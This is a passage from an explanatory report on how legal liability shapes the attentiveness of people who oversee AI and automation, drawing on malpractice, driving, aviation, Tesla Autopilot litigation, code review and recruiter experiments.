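This is the same as p > F ÷ (F + R). If F and R are equal, the physician should follow the AI when it is more likely right than wrong, which is also best for the patient. If F is 50% and R is 75%, figures taken from the brain-bleed case for illustration, the threshold falls from 50% to 40%. A physician who gives the AI a 45% chance of being right would then reduce their expected liability from about 34% to 28% by following it, but would raise the chance of harm from 45% to 55%.

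This also makes checking less valuable to the physician, because a check can protect them only if it might change their decision. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. To justify overruling it for the patient's sake, the physician needs evidence that is at least nine times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. To justify overruling it for self-protection, that ratio must be at least 13.5. The physician therefore has less reason to make checks that would raise only moderate doubts, and may not act on such doubts when they arise.

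Radiologists face more unequal legal risks. Following a false alarm usually leads to unnecessary tests, which are much less likely to end in a lawsuit than a missed bleed. Accepting every flag may therefore be the legally safest policy. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients experience anxiety and further tests as a result. When the AI clears a scan, radiologists still have reason to report anything suspicious, but less reason to search for it if jurors excuse mistakes that the AI also made. Disclosing the AI's error rates could strengthen that excuse. Radiologists trying to protect themselves might therefore examine flagged scans closely and the rest less carefully, which would produce omission errors.

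Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both chemotherapy experiments, gives physicians advice consistent with this incentive. He recommends in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that they accept the AI's advice when in doubt. He adds that a physician who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still overrule it, because avoiding harm also avoids the lawsuit. The blame experiments don't account for the possibility of avoiding harm, because harm occurs in every scenario.

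If the AI is much more accurate than the overseer, an incentive to defer to it prevents harm. However, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) points out that people may still unfairly blame an operator who rightly trusted the AI. Few physicians calculate their liability case by case, and Tacconelli and colleagues expect malpractice norms to affect them mostly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers.

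The legal protection from a second reading creates a different incentive. Suppose one flagged scan in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit over a missed bleed, and losing would cost the radiologist $500,000. Cutting the chance of losing by 22 percentage points is then worth $11 a scan. A radiologist who can do a second reading for less than that has a reason to do it, and the patient gains an independent look if the first reading comes before the AI's output. But a radiologist who records two readings without doing both gains the same $11 if nobody can tell. Conditional liability has the same weakness in De Chiara and colleagues' model. Software could require radiologists to enter a first opinion before seeing the AI's, but it could not ensure that they had looked carefully.

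Sánchez supports a recommendation that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, giving a reason other than the advice itself. If a hospital requires an explanation only when clinicians overrule the AI, it strengthens their incentive to defer by adding paperwork to the choice that jurors already punish more heavily.

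## What happened when liability law changed

Fear of a lawsuit could make radiologists defer to an AI or check its work more carefully. Economists have tested whether legal risk changes behaviour by studying accidents before and after changes in liability law. Their evidence comes mainly from drivers, pilots and doctors, and none of it concerns AI. Most of it measures harm rather than vigilance. More road deaths after a legal change, for example, could mean that people drove less carefully or only that they drove more.

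### Two negligence rules in car accidents

Most US states have moved from contributory negligence to comparative negligence. Under strict contributory negligence, a driver who was partly to blame for a crash recovers no damages. White (1989), in *An Empirical Test of the Comparative and Contributory Negligence Rules*, compared the two rules using rear-end collisions that led to court cases. White's model accounts for court errors and for drivers not knowing in advance whether they will be the injurer or the victim.

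The results suggest that drivers had a stronger incentive to take care under contributory negligence, and that their incentive under comparative negligence was weaker than is efficient. This fits the theoretical point that people may ignore a standard of care if they expect to bear only a small share of the loss.

The main problem is that White used only cases that went to court and judged care by the outcome there. A clearly careless victim has little reason to sue under contributory negligence, but may still win some damages under comparative negligence. Victims in court could therefore look less careful under comparative negligence even if nobody drove differently.

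Juries may also treat the same conduct differently under the old and new rules. Shanley's *Comparative Negligence and Jury Behavior* examined 675 car-accident trials in San Francisco in the 1970s, about half under each rule. Juries did not strictly follow either rule, so the new law changed awards less than it could have. If juries overlooked small faults under the old rule to avoid leaving victims without compensation, drivers would look more careful under that rule than they were.

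### No-fault insurance and road deaths

Under no-fault insurance, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and victims can sue the other driver only if their injuries pass a set threshold. Massachusetts introduced the first US system in 1971, and 16 states had one by 1975. Careless drivers then faced fewer lawsuits, so they had less reason to be careful.

Most of these states made insurance compulsory at the same time, which could also have affected driving. Cohen and Dehejia (2003) tried to separate the two changes in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*. Using data from 1970 to 1998, they compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but kept ordinary fault rules. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for national trends. No-fault was associated with about 6% more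 road deaths, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 a year across the country.

The main threat to this estimate is that something else may have changed in the states that adopted no-fault. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at a four-year window around each change in the law, the estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They point out that the narrower window leaves far fewer observations. But one would also expect a smaller estimate if part of the 6% came from slower changes unrelated to the law.

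Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, studied all US states from 1968 to 1994. They corrected for the possibility that states chose no-fault for reasons related to their accident rates, though this correction depends on modelling those reasons properly. They also found more deaths under no-fault, and Cohen and Dehejia place their own 6% estimate at the low end of Cummins and colleagues' range.

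Other researchers disagree. According to Cohen and Dehejia, Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that no-fault increased deaths, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran the analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Two other teams found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia object that the earlier studies did not separate no-fault from compulsory insurance. According to an essay on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, researchers have made nearly a dozen attempts to answer the question, and the evidence is mixed.

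One reason to expect only a small effect on deaths is that no-fault mainly prevents lawsuits over relatively minor injuries, as Knowledge at Wharton notes. The family of someone killed in a crash could usually still sue, so no-fault would have to increase deaths indirectly, by making people less careful drivers in general.

Cohen and Dehejia also estimate that each one-point fall in the percentage of drivers without insurance leads to about 2% more deaths. This would be moral hazard, since insured drivers have less to lose. They used compulsory insurance laws as a source of change in how many people had insurance, in effect dividing the laws' effect on deaths by their effect on the number of uninsured drivers. The laws reduced the uninsured share by 2.4 percentage points. But when Cohen and Dehejia estimated the laws' effect on deaths directly, it was not significant, and their main estimate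 pointed towards fewer deaths. The 2% figure may therefore be sensitive to which years and controls they included. *On the Road Again* gives some independent support for moral hazard, reporting that from 1982 to 2006, road deaths rose when states required drivers to buy more cover.

### Pilots who could no longer sue the manufacturer

A 1994 change in US aviation law is a closer parallel to moving liability from an AI developer to an overseer. The General Aviation Revitalization Act ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old, so owners, pilots and their families could no longer recover crash losses from the manufacturer. These aircraft had been built long before, so the law could change how carefully people used them but not how well they were made.

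Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared aircraft on either side of the 18-year limit, before and after the law. They found that losing the right to sue reduced an aircraft's chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74% a year. The reduction was almost the same for aircraft that turned 18 after 1994. When they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no reduction, which suggests that the result is not merely an effect of aircraft turning 18. Tabarrok gave the published estimate as 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

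Tabarrok attributes the improvement largely to modest changes in how much people flew and in what conditions. The share of affected aircraft in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low base. Pilots also became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the mix of aircraft changed. If owners retired their least safe aircraft, the accident rate among the rest would fall without anyone flying more carefully. The evidence on seat belts and flight plans also comes only from aircraft that had accidents. Helland and Tabarrok tried to reduce this bias by looking separately at accidents that officials blamed entirely on the weather, since those should involve a more typical mix of pilots.

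Manufacturers' liability can also affect safety by changing what people buy. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%. The fleet aged as a result, which they estimate raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

### Malpractice law and the quality of care

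American courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do. Many states once compared them only with doctors in the same area, but later switched to a national standard. This raised the required standard of care where local care had been poor, and arguably lowered it where local care had been good.

Frakes and Jena (2015), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, studied about 16 states that made the switch between 1977 and 2005. They compared changes in those states' hospital records with changes in other states' records. They also studied caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce the penalty for malpractice without changing the standard of care. The table gives their simplest estimates, converted from logarithms into percentages. A minus sign means less harm.

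| Measure | National standard, low-quality states | National standard, high-quality states | Cap on damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −7% | +5% | +1% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −42% | −1% | 0% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −33% | +5% | −8% |
| Preventable delivery complications | −33% | +12% | −5% |

All four measures improved significantly in states where the standard rose. Most of the estimates for high-quality states were not significant, and none of the estimates for damage caps in the table was significant at the usual 5% level. Frakes and Jena compare changing the standard to changing a speed limit, and capping damages to changing the fine for speeding.

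States with poor care might have improved even if the law had not changed, but Frakes and Jena found no sign that they were already catching up beforehand. The high-quality states also did not clearly get worse, as they might have if all states were drifting towards the average. Still, the effects are very large for a change in how courts judge negligence, and they come from only some of the 16 states. The published version, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), says only that quality "may improve" when the law demands more.

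The small effect of caps is less surprising, because most doctors have malpractice insurance and insurers usually don't raise a doctor's premium after a claim. A cap therefore mainly saves the insurer money, while a lawsuit still takes up the doctor's time, causes stress and harms their reputation. Caps can reduce those burdens only if they discourage patients from suing.

Some researchers have found that caps on damages do harm patients. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found more preventable adverse events in hospitals after five states adopted them in the early 2000s. With so few states, other changes in their hospitals around the same time could explain the result.

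Reviews of the wider literature mostly report no effect. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. An editorial published with the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), cautions that combining subtle legal reforms with other measures of risk, such as premiums, may have hidden real effects. It adds that doctors tend to understand the law incompletely and do not respond to actual differences in their exposure to liability. If so, the national standard may have worked mainly through hospitals and insurers that knew the rules.

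*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review funded by a hospital association, covers one reform that changes how defendants share a loss. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the full amount from any one defendant, such as the hospital, even if a doctor was mostly at fault. Many states have limited this, so each defendant's payment depends more on its own share of the fault. In obstetrics, Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which quality improved after such limits, three in which it did not detectably change and none in which it fell. We would expect this if doctors took more care once they could rely less on the hospital to pay, but some of the outcomes, such as fewer babies with fetal alcohol syndrome, have little to do with a doctor's vigilance. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that few studies in this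 field correct for a bias that can arise when states change their laws at different times.

### Liability rules in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the liability rule and directly observe how much care people take. *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990) examined accidents that one person can prevent, and their *An Experimental Study of Two-Actor Accidents* (1992) extended the work to accidents in which both parties can take precautions. According to a summary of their research grant on Grantome, real-world records lack much of the information needed to test the theory.

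Choices close to the predicted equilibrium would be stronger evidence for the model under rules where straying from it costs participants little. In the earlier numerical example, an overseer who bears every loss should catch 50% of errors, but catching only 40% raises their expected cost by $5, from $375 to $380 a case. If the overseer instead bears losses only if they catch fewer than 50%, the same lapse raises their expected cost from $125 to $380. Participants who choose the required level of care under that rule may be avoiding an obvious penalty, without weighing costs and benefits as the model assumes.

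Participants in an experiment like this also get whatever level of caution they choose, whereas an overseer who decides to check carefully may still get distracted.

### Applying the evidence to overseers of AI

Drivers and pilots can die in the accidents they cause, while someone checking an AI's loan decisions is in no physical danger. Cohen and Dehejia raise the possibility that drivers are already careful because they fear for their own safety, so the law adds little. If so, liability might matter more to an overseer who has no such fear. But pilots apparently responded to losing the right to sue, so legal incentives seem to matter even to people whose own lives are at risk.

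Clinicians and engineers who oversee AI usually have insurance or an employer who pays any damages, so the malpractice evidence may be a better guide to their behaviour. It suggests that larger damages awards would do little to make them vigilant, while a stricter standard of care might do more. If courts expected a reviewer to compare an AI's summary with the original documents, a hospital or software company could write that step into its procedures, and staff would not need to know the law.

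Liability may also influence deliberate choices more than momentary lapses. Most of the changes Helland and Tabarrok recorded were decisions pilots could make before take-off, such as whether to fly at night. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe research on US military bases, where doctors are immune from malpractice suits when they treat active-duty patients. Immunity led doctors to order fewer diagnostic procedures but had no detectable effect on birth outcomes. An overseer can likewise decide to open the source documents or review fewer cases a day, but a legal penalty is less likely to stop their mind from wandering in the fourth hour of a shift, because they don't choose to let it wander. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured lapses of attention separately.

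The aviation estimate also depends on the manufacturer having finished its work years earlier. An AI developer can change its system at any time, and might invest less in accuracy once users bear the losses. Overseers might then check more, but more errors could still get through.

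## Pilots, drivers, clinicians and code reviewers at work

Economists can compare behaviour before and after a change in liability law, but most people who oversee machines work for years under a single rule. Pilots, drivers, doctors and programmers are all responsible in some way for errors a machine contributed to, and researchers and courts have recorded how some of them check the machine's work. These records rarely include a similar group with less responsibility. They can show that responsible people still become inattentive, but not how much less attentive they would be without that responsibility.

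### Pilots

Under US federal aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft and has final authority over it, with no exception for when an autopilot is flying. Inattention can also cost captains their licences or their lives, so few overseers have stronger reasons to stay alert.

Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, studied what pilots think about while automation does part of the work. Eighteen experienced pilots flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers periodically asked them whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more broadly (such as planning ahead), or something else. At the lower of the aircraft's two main levels of automation for an arrival, a computer works out where the aircraft should go and the pilot steers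 by hand.

At the higher level of automation, pilots reported more "big picture" thoughts about the flight but no more unrelated thoughts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are commercial airliners too automated?* Big-picture thinking is one of the benefits that automation is supposed to bring. Pilots' minds tended to wander when the flight was going smoothly and they did not need to interact with the automation. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, said computers should let pilots participate more at these times.

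The comparison between the two levels is imperfect because the pilots chose when to use the automation, and they may have chosen the higher level when they had more to plan. The question about their thoughts also did not measure whether they were checking the instruments. A pilot can scan the instruments out of habit while thinking about something else, or overlook a gauge while thinking hard about the flight.

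Another experiment with airline pilots suggests that mind wandering may matter for safety. Casner (2014) reports that pilots' manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often while using automation tended to do worse on these tasks. Mind wandering might erode these skills, or pilots with weaker skills might find the automation harder to follow and so lose focus.

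All these pilots would have had the same legal duty in a busy descent as in a quiet one, but their attention varied with what the flight required of them. Keeping people involved in the work may therefore hold their attention in a way that duty alone cannot. This fits the earlier experiment in which telling airline pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

### Drivers who must watch and drivers who need not

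Most cars with automated steering are at Level 2 on the driving automation scale set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At this level, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road and respond to hazards. The driver therefore still has the ordinary legal duty to drive safely.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the rules differ for vehicles that can drive themselves without supervision. The person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while its self-driving feature is engaged. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for that instead. The user-in-charge must still take over when the vehicle signals them to with enough notice, and keeps duties such as having insurance.

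Before authorising a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The immunity therefore removes the driver's responsibility only where the law expects no vigilance. Someone using a Level 2 system in Britain is still the driver. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody can yet study how users-in-charge behave.

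One weakness of relying on Level 2 drivers is that they adapt to the devices meant to keep them attentive. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported that volunteers given a Tesla to drive for about a month learned to respond to attention reminders before the warnings escalated. A driver can respond in time by nudging the wheel without looking at the road.

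### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The vehicle carried a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and the software. According to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never predicted her path. The safety driver was looking down towards a mobile phone and had been glancing away from the road for an extended period.

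The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign legal liability. Its *Highway Accident Report* on the crash gives the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because the driver was distracted by the phone. It also lists contributing failures at Uber, including inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against complacency.

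The safety driver had been on the road for only about 19 minutes when the crash happened, so a long shift cannot explain the inattention. Fortune (2019) reports that the driver was watching a video, and that less than five months earlier Uber had gone from two safety drivers per vehicle to one. The Uber unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. A second person in the car would have been well placed to notice the driver watching a video, but might also have relied on the driver to watch the road, as some paired inspectors relied on each other in laboratory experiments.

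Uber faced no criminal charge. It soon settled with the victim's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

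The safety driver looked away even though an overseer who could go to prison for inattention has much more at stake than the few cents offered in a laboratory. The threat may have seemed remote after many uneventful drives, or people may reach for a phone without weighing the consequences at all. The case is also a poor guide to how often safety drivers look away, since those who looked up in time were not investigated.

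By contrast, Uber could change the technology and the working conditions directly. It told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, an improvement that changing the safety driver's legal position could not have produced.

### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee, the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, knew he was responsible for watching the road. In April 2019, he was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

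The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which separates agreed facts from disputed ones, records McGee's testimony that he had understood before the crash that reacting to a stop sign was his job, not the car's. Yet in three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", which the car records when a driver is repeatedly inattentive. He frequently responded to a strikeout by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

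He also wrongly believed that his car would stop for a parked one, though he knew that it would not stop at every sign or in all circumstances. The car detected the parked vehicle, a pedestrian, the stop sign and the edge of the road, but it did not warn him of them or engage its emergency brakes. In the terms of the economic models, he was an overseer who bore responsibility and overrated the system. Such a driver can accept in principle that any crash will be his fault and still see little danger in looking down for a moment.

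If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The two sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

It is harder to show that Autopilot caused the distraction. Drivers dropped phones and crashed before Tesla existed, and others have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have handled his phone at that point in an ordinary car. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit for that road, and the parties disagreed about whether this switched off automatic braking.

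Tesla had given drivers conflicting messages about their role. In the owner's manual, it warned them to pay full attention and to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads. In a commercial from before McGee bought his car, it stated that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", though there is no evidence that McGee saw it. The software also let him use automatic steering on a two-lane country road. Tesla recorded his repeated inattention but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the system.

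In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Insurance Journal (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The compensatory sums are Tesla's 33% share of a total loss of about $129 million. McGee's share would be about $86 million, far more than most drivers or their insurers could pay. He had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, so this figure does not show what he paid.

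With punitive damages, Tesla would owe nearly twice the total loss, although the jury put most of the fault on the driver. Payments that exceed the loss can in theory fully motivate both parties, but only if each expects its payment in advance, and this verdict came six years after the crash. Companies that follow product-liability cases will probably learn from it sooner than drivers will. A manufacturer could respond by keeping the system off unsuitable roads or locking out drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings. Either change would reduce the need for a vigilant driver rather than make drivers more vigilant.

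The verdict may still be overturned. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. The case then went to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists it as pending.

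Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The Chamber objects to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to order judgment for Tesla or a new trial, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds liability, they ask it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

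Juries have not always blamed the company. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla blameless. The driver's side brought that suit, whereas Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. A driver can't tell from either verdict what share of the loss they would bear in another crash.

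### Clinicians

A doctor who uses AI still owes the patient reasonable care under malpractice law, and following the system's advice is not in itself a defence. Patients may also have a claim against the hospital or developer. There is little evidence on how courts will divide the blame, apart from the experiments with mock jurors.

In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive adopted in 2024 makes it easier to hold developers liable. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person injured by a defect does not have to prove that the developer was careless. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove one. The rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

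Under the directive, a developer owes a patient the same amount even if somebody else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm. National law determines whether the doctor was negligent and whether the developer can recover part of the money from the doctor, so a European doctor's share of a loss may vary between countries even when the software is the same. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove.

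In June 2025, by contrast, US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, a bill to protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals, such as doctors, use their systems. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the system, including its design specifications and known limits. The professional would remain responsible for using the system carefully.

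This bargain resembles the case in which Obidzinski and Oytana found full overseer liability to be best, where overseers know how accurate the system is. Publishing specifications could give doctors some of that knowledge, but they can't learn from an average accuracy figure how the system performs on their own patients. Publication also wouldn't help a doctor who has read the figures and still trusts the system too much.

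In the MASAI trial in Sweden, which involved about 80,000 women, AI took over part of the work of reading mammograms without any change in who was responsible. The software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read most of the low-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists made about 44% fewer readings than under the usual system of two readers for every scan, and they found at least as many cancers because the software directed their checking to where it was most useful.

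That result doesn't measure how often radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. The number of cancers found in a trial can rise overall while radiologists become worse at spotting those the software misses, as the ten British breast-screening readers did in the experiment Sánchez describes.

Working with AI may also affect how well doctors perform without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth about 28% of the time before the change and about 22% afterwards. The doctors' legal duty stayed the same, but they might have lost skill or grown used to waiting for a prompt. However, the researchers compared two periods, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could account for some of the fall.

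### Code reviewers

No special body of law governs who is responsible for faulty AI-written code, and the EU's product liability rules do not cover purely financial losses like Moonwell's. Contracts and project rules mostly determine who is responsible. Under the documentation for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, contributors who use AI assistants must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code.

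A signature shows who is answerable for the code, but not whether that person understood it. The submitter and the maintainer who reviews the change may also each leave some of the checking to the other.

Approval records are only indirect evidence of how much reviewers check. Miku Watanabe and colleagues examined 567 changes written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and submitted to 157 open-source projects. They reported in 2025 that maintainers accepted about 84% of the changes, more than half of those without modification. This could mean that the code was good, that submitters had already fixed it, or that maintainers approved it without checking it carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues could calculate a catch rate because they knew where the defects were, but nobody has that information for ordinary submissions.

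Reports of outages don't provide the missing evidence. Amazon did not blame a reviewer's approval for its cloud disruption, and the published accounts of the Moonwell loss do not single out any reviewer. Either company could learn more by recording, for every serious fault, whether a reviewer had opened the relevant file and whether anything on the screen could have revealed the problem.

### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

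Field experiments avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to different systems. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform. Each recruiter assessed 44 job applications, deciding whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a set level. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

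One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had a system that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a benchmark that was always right. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their system was and gave them feedback on the first 12 applications, eight of which came with its recommendations. For each of the remaining 32 applications, the website recorded how long the recruiters spent and how many sections they opened.

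Dell'Acqua's model explains why the better system might produce worse decisions. As in Holstein and colleagues' model, people work out an answer themselves only if the gain in accuracy is worth the effort. Dell'Acqua also assumes that this effort always produces the right answer. In a simplified version, the effort is worthwhile only when the AI's chance of error exceeds C, the burden of the effort as a fraction of the value of being right.

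Suppose C is 0.2. With a 75% accurate AI, the recruiter checks every application and gets them all right. With an 85% accurate AI, the recruiter accepts every recommendation and gets 85% right. The net value of each decision to the recruiter rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The employer is worse off because it gets less accurate decisions and doesn't benefit from the effort saved.

Dell'Acqua assumes that recruiters who make an effort judge candidates correctly, which favours the weaker AI. In reality, recruiters can look carefully and still misjudge someone. Dell'Acqua accepts this but still expects a trade-off between the AI's accuracy and recruiters' effort.

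The recruiters behaved roughly as predicted. Those with the 85% accurate system followed its advice more often, spent less time on each application and opened fewer sections than those with the 75% accurate system. Recruiters with the 75% accurate system also spent more time than those with no AI, and they were more accurate on average than those with the 85% accurate system. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Part of the benefit may have come from better-judged confidence.

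Even equal accuracy would imply very different catch rates. Suppose both groups made the right decision 85% of the time and never overturned a correct recommendation. The group with the weaker AI would have corrected 10 of the AI's 25 errors per 100 applications, a catch rate of 40%, and the other group would have caught none. But both groups probably rejected some correct recommendations, so their true catch rates are unknown.

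Most of the weaker system's advantage came from experienced recruiters. They tended to think for themselves, which helped when the AI was often wrong, but they did worse than less experienced recruiters when the AI was always right.

These results don't make a strong case for buying bad software. On average, recruiters made better decisions with either imperfect system than with no AI. They also had little money at stake. They received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, or about 60 cents for each application that counted. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy, removing a 15% chance of error was worth only about 9 cents. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive. An employer could test this by giving everyone the 85% accurate system and varying only the bonus, or by telling some recruiters that a manager would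 review their mistakes.

### Umpires whom a machine could overrule

In professional tennis, people decided first and a machine checked them, the reverse of the usual order. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, then settled it on a screen in front of the crowd. Officials made their calls without seeing the system's answer. They had a reason to take more care, because they knew it might publicly contradict them, but also a reason to take less, because it could correct their mistakes.

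Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' initial calls in 109 men's matches played before players could challenge calls with those in 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could identify mistakes even when nobody challenged them. The table shows the changes after adjusting for differences in the shots, the score and the type of match.

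| Where the ball landed | Mistake | Change in the mistake rate with challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Calling it in | +8.6 percentage points |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | Calling it out | −4.1 percentage points |
| Within 100 mm of the line | Either | −1.1 percentage points (not significant) |
| Within 100 mm of the line, excluding serves | Either | −2.3 percentage points (weak evidence) |

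The officials did not become less accurate overall, so there is no sign that they relied on the machine to catch their mistakes, but the kinds of mistakes they made changed. Before the challenges, they wrongly called "in" about a quarter of the balls that landed just outside the line, so an increase of 8.6 percentage points raised that error rate by about a third.

Almog and colleagues attribute the officials' shift towards mistaken "in" calls to what happens after a reversal. If an official wrongly calls a ball in, the correction usually decides the point. If an official wrongly calls it out, play has already stopped, and the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Challenges corrected about 34% of the mistaken "in" calls near the line but only 22% of the mistaken "out" calls, so a desire to avoid detection would not by itself explain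 the shift.

The officials' behaviour within matches supports this explanation. After a public reversal, they adjusted their next close calls to avoid repeating the mistake, and they adjusted more strongly after wrongly calling a ball out. However, players chose which calls to challenge, so the pattern is only suggestive evidence that the reversals caused these adjustments.

The larger comparison is also limited because tournaments did not adopt challenges at random and the data do not identify individual officials. Almog and colleagues estimate that the change for balls landing just outside the line differed from the change for balls just inside it by 14.5 percentage points. When they compared only events that appeared in both periods, the gap fell to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. A senior official told them that training and assessment had not changed substantially,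 and that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Television replays had exposed mistakes even before 2006, so the new system added immediate public correction to existing scrutiny.

Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. If both matter equally and corrections cost nothing, Almog and colleagues calculate that the officials' response raises the amount worth spending on the system by about 32%. If an uncorrected "in" mistake is more than about four times as damaging as an uncorrected "out" mistake, the response makes the system less valuable.

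People who oversee AI might respond to an uneven audit in the same way. If a software company investigates every faulty change that reviewers approved but never looks at the good changes they rejected, reviewers may reject more changes. They would then catch more faulty changes without reading the code more carefully.

### Why the settings cannot be compared directly

Comparing these occupations can't show whether people who carry more responsibility are more vigilant, because the occupations differ in too many other ways, some of which are described below.

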